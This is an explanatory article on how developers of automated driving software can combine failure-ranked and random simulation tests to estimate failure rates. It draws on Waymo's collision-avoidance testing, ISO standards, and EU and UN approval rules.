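Importance sampling works only if every scenario that the system could fail has some chance of being drawn. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states this condition for simulated overtaking. A developer who runs only the top 500 of 10,000 ranked tests gives the other 9,500 no chance of being drawn. Weighting the 500 results cannot correct for this, because none of them come from the omitted tests.

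In Waymo's BAMS experiment, weighted random draws kept the failure-rate estimate unbiased but found only 51% of the failures, compared with 80% for the top of a sorted list. A developer who needs both to find failures and to estimate their rate can run some top-ranked tests and some random ones, as in the example with 500 of each.

### What the developer doesn't see after stopping early

In that example, the top 500 tests contained 40 of an estimated 59 failures, so the predictor's recall was about 68%, though given the uncertainty it could be anywhere from 28% to 98%. Without the random tests, the developer would know of only those 40 failures, and the predictor would seem to have missed none because it had ranked them all highly.

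A long series of passes doesn't show that the remaining tests would pass. If the last 200 of the top 500 tests all pass, the developer has good reason to think that similar tests further down the list will pass too. But the dangerous misses are tests that the model confidently predicts will pass, such as a very long straight road on which a new version of the driving software starts to weave, and these are at the bottom of the list. Adding up the predicted scores of the remaining tests isn't a reliable way to estimate how many would fail, since the scores are often uncalibrated and come from the same model that ranked the missed tests too low.

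The usual answer is to reserve a fixed share of every run for random tests. The rule of three gives an idea of how large it should be. This table assumes that 9,500 low-ranked tests remain, that each takes a minute, and that all the random ones pass:

| Random tests | Failure rate still possible | Failures still possible | Time on ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 285 | 10 minutes |
| 500 | 0.6% | 57 | 50 minutes |
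| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 5 hours |

A fixed percentage is a poor rule for deciding how many random tests to run, because what they can show depends on their number. Ten per cent of a 4,800-test night is 480 tests, which is enough to notice if the predictor is missing many failures. If slow simulations allow only 195 tests a night, ten per cent is about 20. Even if all 20 pass, the failure rate in the remaining tests could still be about 14%.

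Random sampling is also a poor way to find one particular failure. If only one of the 9,500 tests fails, the developer has to run 9,025 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. This is a reason to run the full set periodically. The developer can spread a full run over 19 nights by drawing 500 new random tests each night without repeats. But if the software changes every day, the 19 batches run on 19 different versions. Before a release, it is better to run every test on the final version. If that takes too long, the developer has to rely on a sample.

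Part of the reserved share can go to coverage-based tests, which should reach unfamiliar kinds of situation sooner. These tests can also count towards the failure rate, as long as the developer chooses them at random within each kind. If there are 50 kinds with 190 roads in each, drawing ten roads from every kind gives 500 tests, each with a weight of 19.

### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

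Waymo uses collision-avoidance tests to help decide whether its software is ready to drive without a person behind the wheel. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, sober human driver in the same situation. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, because the aim is not to estimate a crash rate.

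The software must have no more collisions than the model, and no more events likely to cause serious injury. This applies within every group of similar conflicts, as well as for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, so good results in one group can't offset poor results in another.

Comparing two drivers on the same tests removes part of the bias, because extra hard scenarios make the tests harder for both. Ranking scenarios by predicted failure would reintroduce that bias. Suppose the software and the driver model each fail in 10 of 1,000 scenarios, but in different ones. A predictor trained on the software's failures might put eight of them in the top 100, along with one of the driver model's. After those 100 tests, the software would appear to fail eight times as often as the driver model, even though both fail equally often across all 1,000 scenarios.

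Waymo checks its choice of scenarios without using the software's results. Kusano and colleagues describe how the company varies the reaction time of a model of a human driver and tests whether the model's failure rate in a group of scenarios changes significantly. If it doesn't, those scenarios are too easy or too hard to distinguish good driving from bad, and Waymo adds more. The company also prefers covering a broad range of situations to testing each one exhaustively, and it uses other methods to search for unknown dangers. None of the paper's guiding principles for choosing scenarios involves predicting failures with machine learning.

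### What standards and regulations require

According to ISO, the international standard ISO 34505 covers criteria for prioritising tests, such as how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and ways to optimise sets of prioritised tests. The final draft has an annex on sorting tests by several criteria. It defines *prospective scenario criticality* as the danger that testers expect before a run. This is similar to a failure predictor's score, but the draft suggests measuring it with a formula, a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. The scope and definitions don't mention models trained on past failures.

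A newer standard, ISO/PAS 34506, deals with simulators. ISO published it on 7 October 2026 as *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of assessment: how well a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The standard can support the claim that a simulated failure is credible, but its scope excludes the evaluation of driving performance and does not cover the order of tests or the failure rate of a partial run.

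EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its original version suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. They must show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A prioritised test run can contribute to the evidence for individual scenarios, but the overall comparison needs a representative or weighted sample.

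The regulation also requires manufacturers to let the approval authority inspect how they select scenarios, and allows the authority to look at test coverage. A manufacturer that used a failure predictor to skip tests would presumably have to explain it there, although the rules on scenario selection don't mention learned rankings. (The European Commission (2026) adopted amendments to the annex on compliance testing in March.)

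A UN body adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One part, UN Regulation 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than a fifth do, the regulation fails.

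The UN rules centre on a *safety case*, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

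The manufacturer can still use a learned test order, but has to match the evidence to the claim. A ranked run can support the claim that engineers searched hard for failures and fixed those they found. To support a claim that the car fails in fewer than one in a thousand situations, the safety case would also have to include the random tests, their weights and the uncertainty of the result.

Assessors may run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Under a proposed explanation of the UN regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they can choose scenarios using the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. A model that predicts failures could help them find hard scenarios. But scenarios chosen this way wouldn't be a random sample, so the car's failure rate would still be unknown even if it passed every test.

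Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU approves automated cars without resolving the uncertainty about how they will behave, and relies on monitoring and adjustment once they are on the market. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

Monitoring cars in service avoids the sampling problem, because they encounter each scenario as often as it really occurs, but it is slow. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years to reach that total, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.
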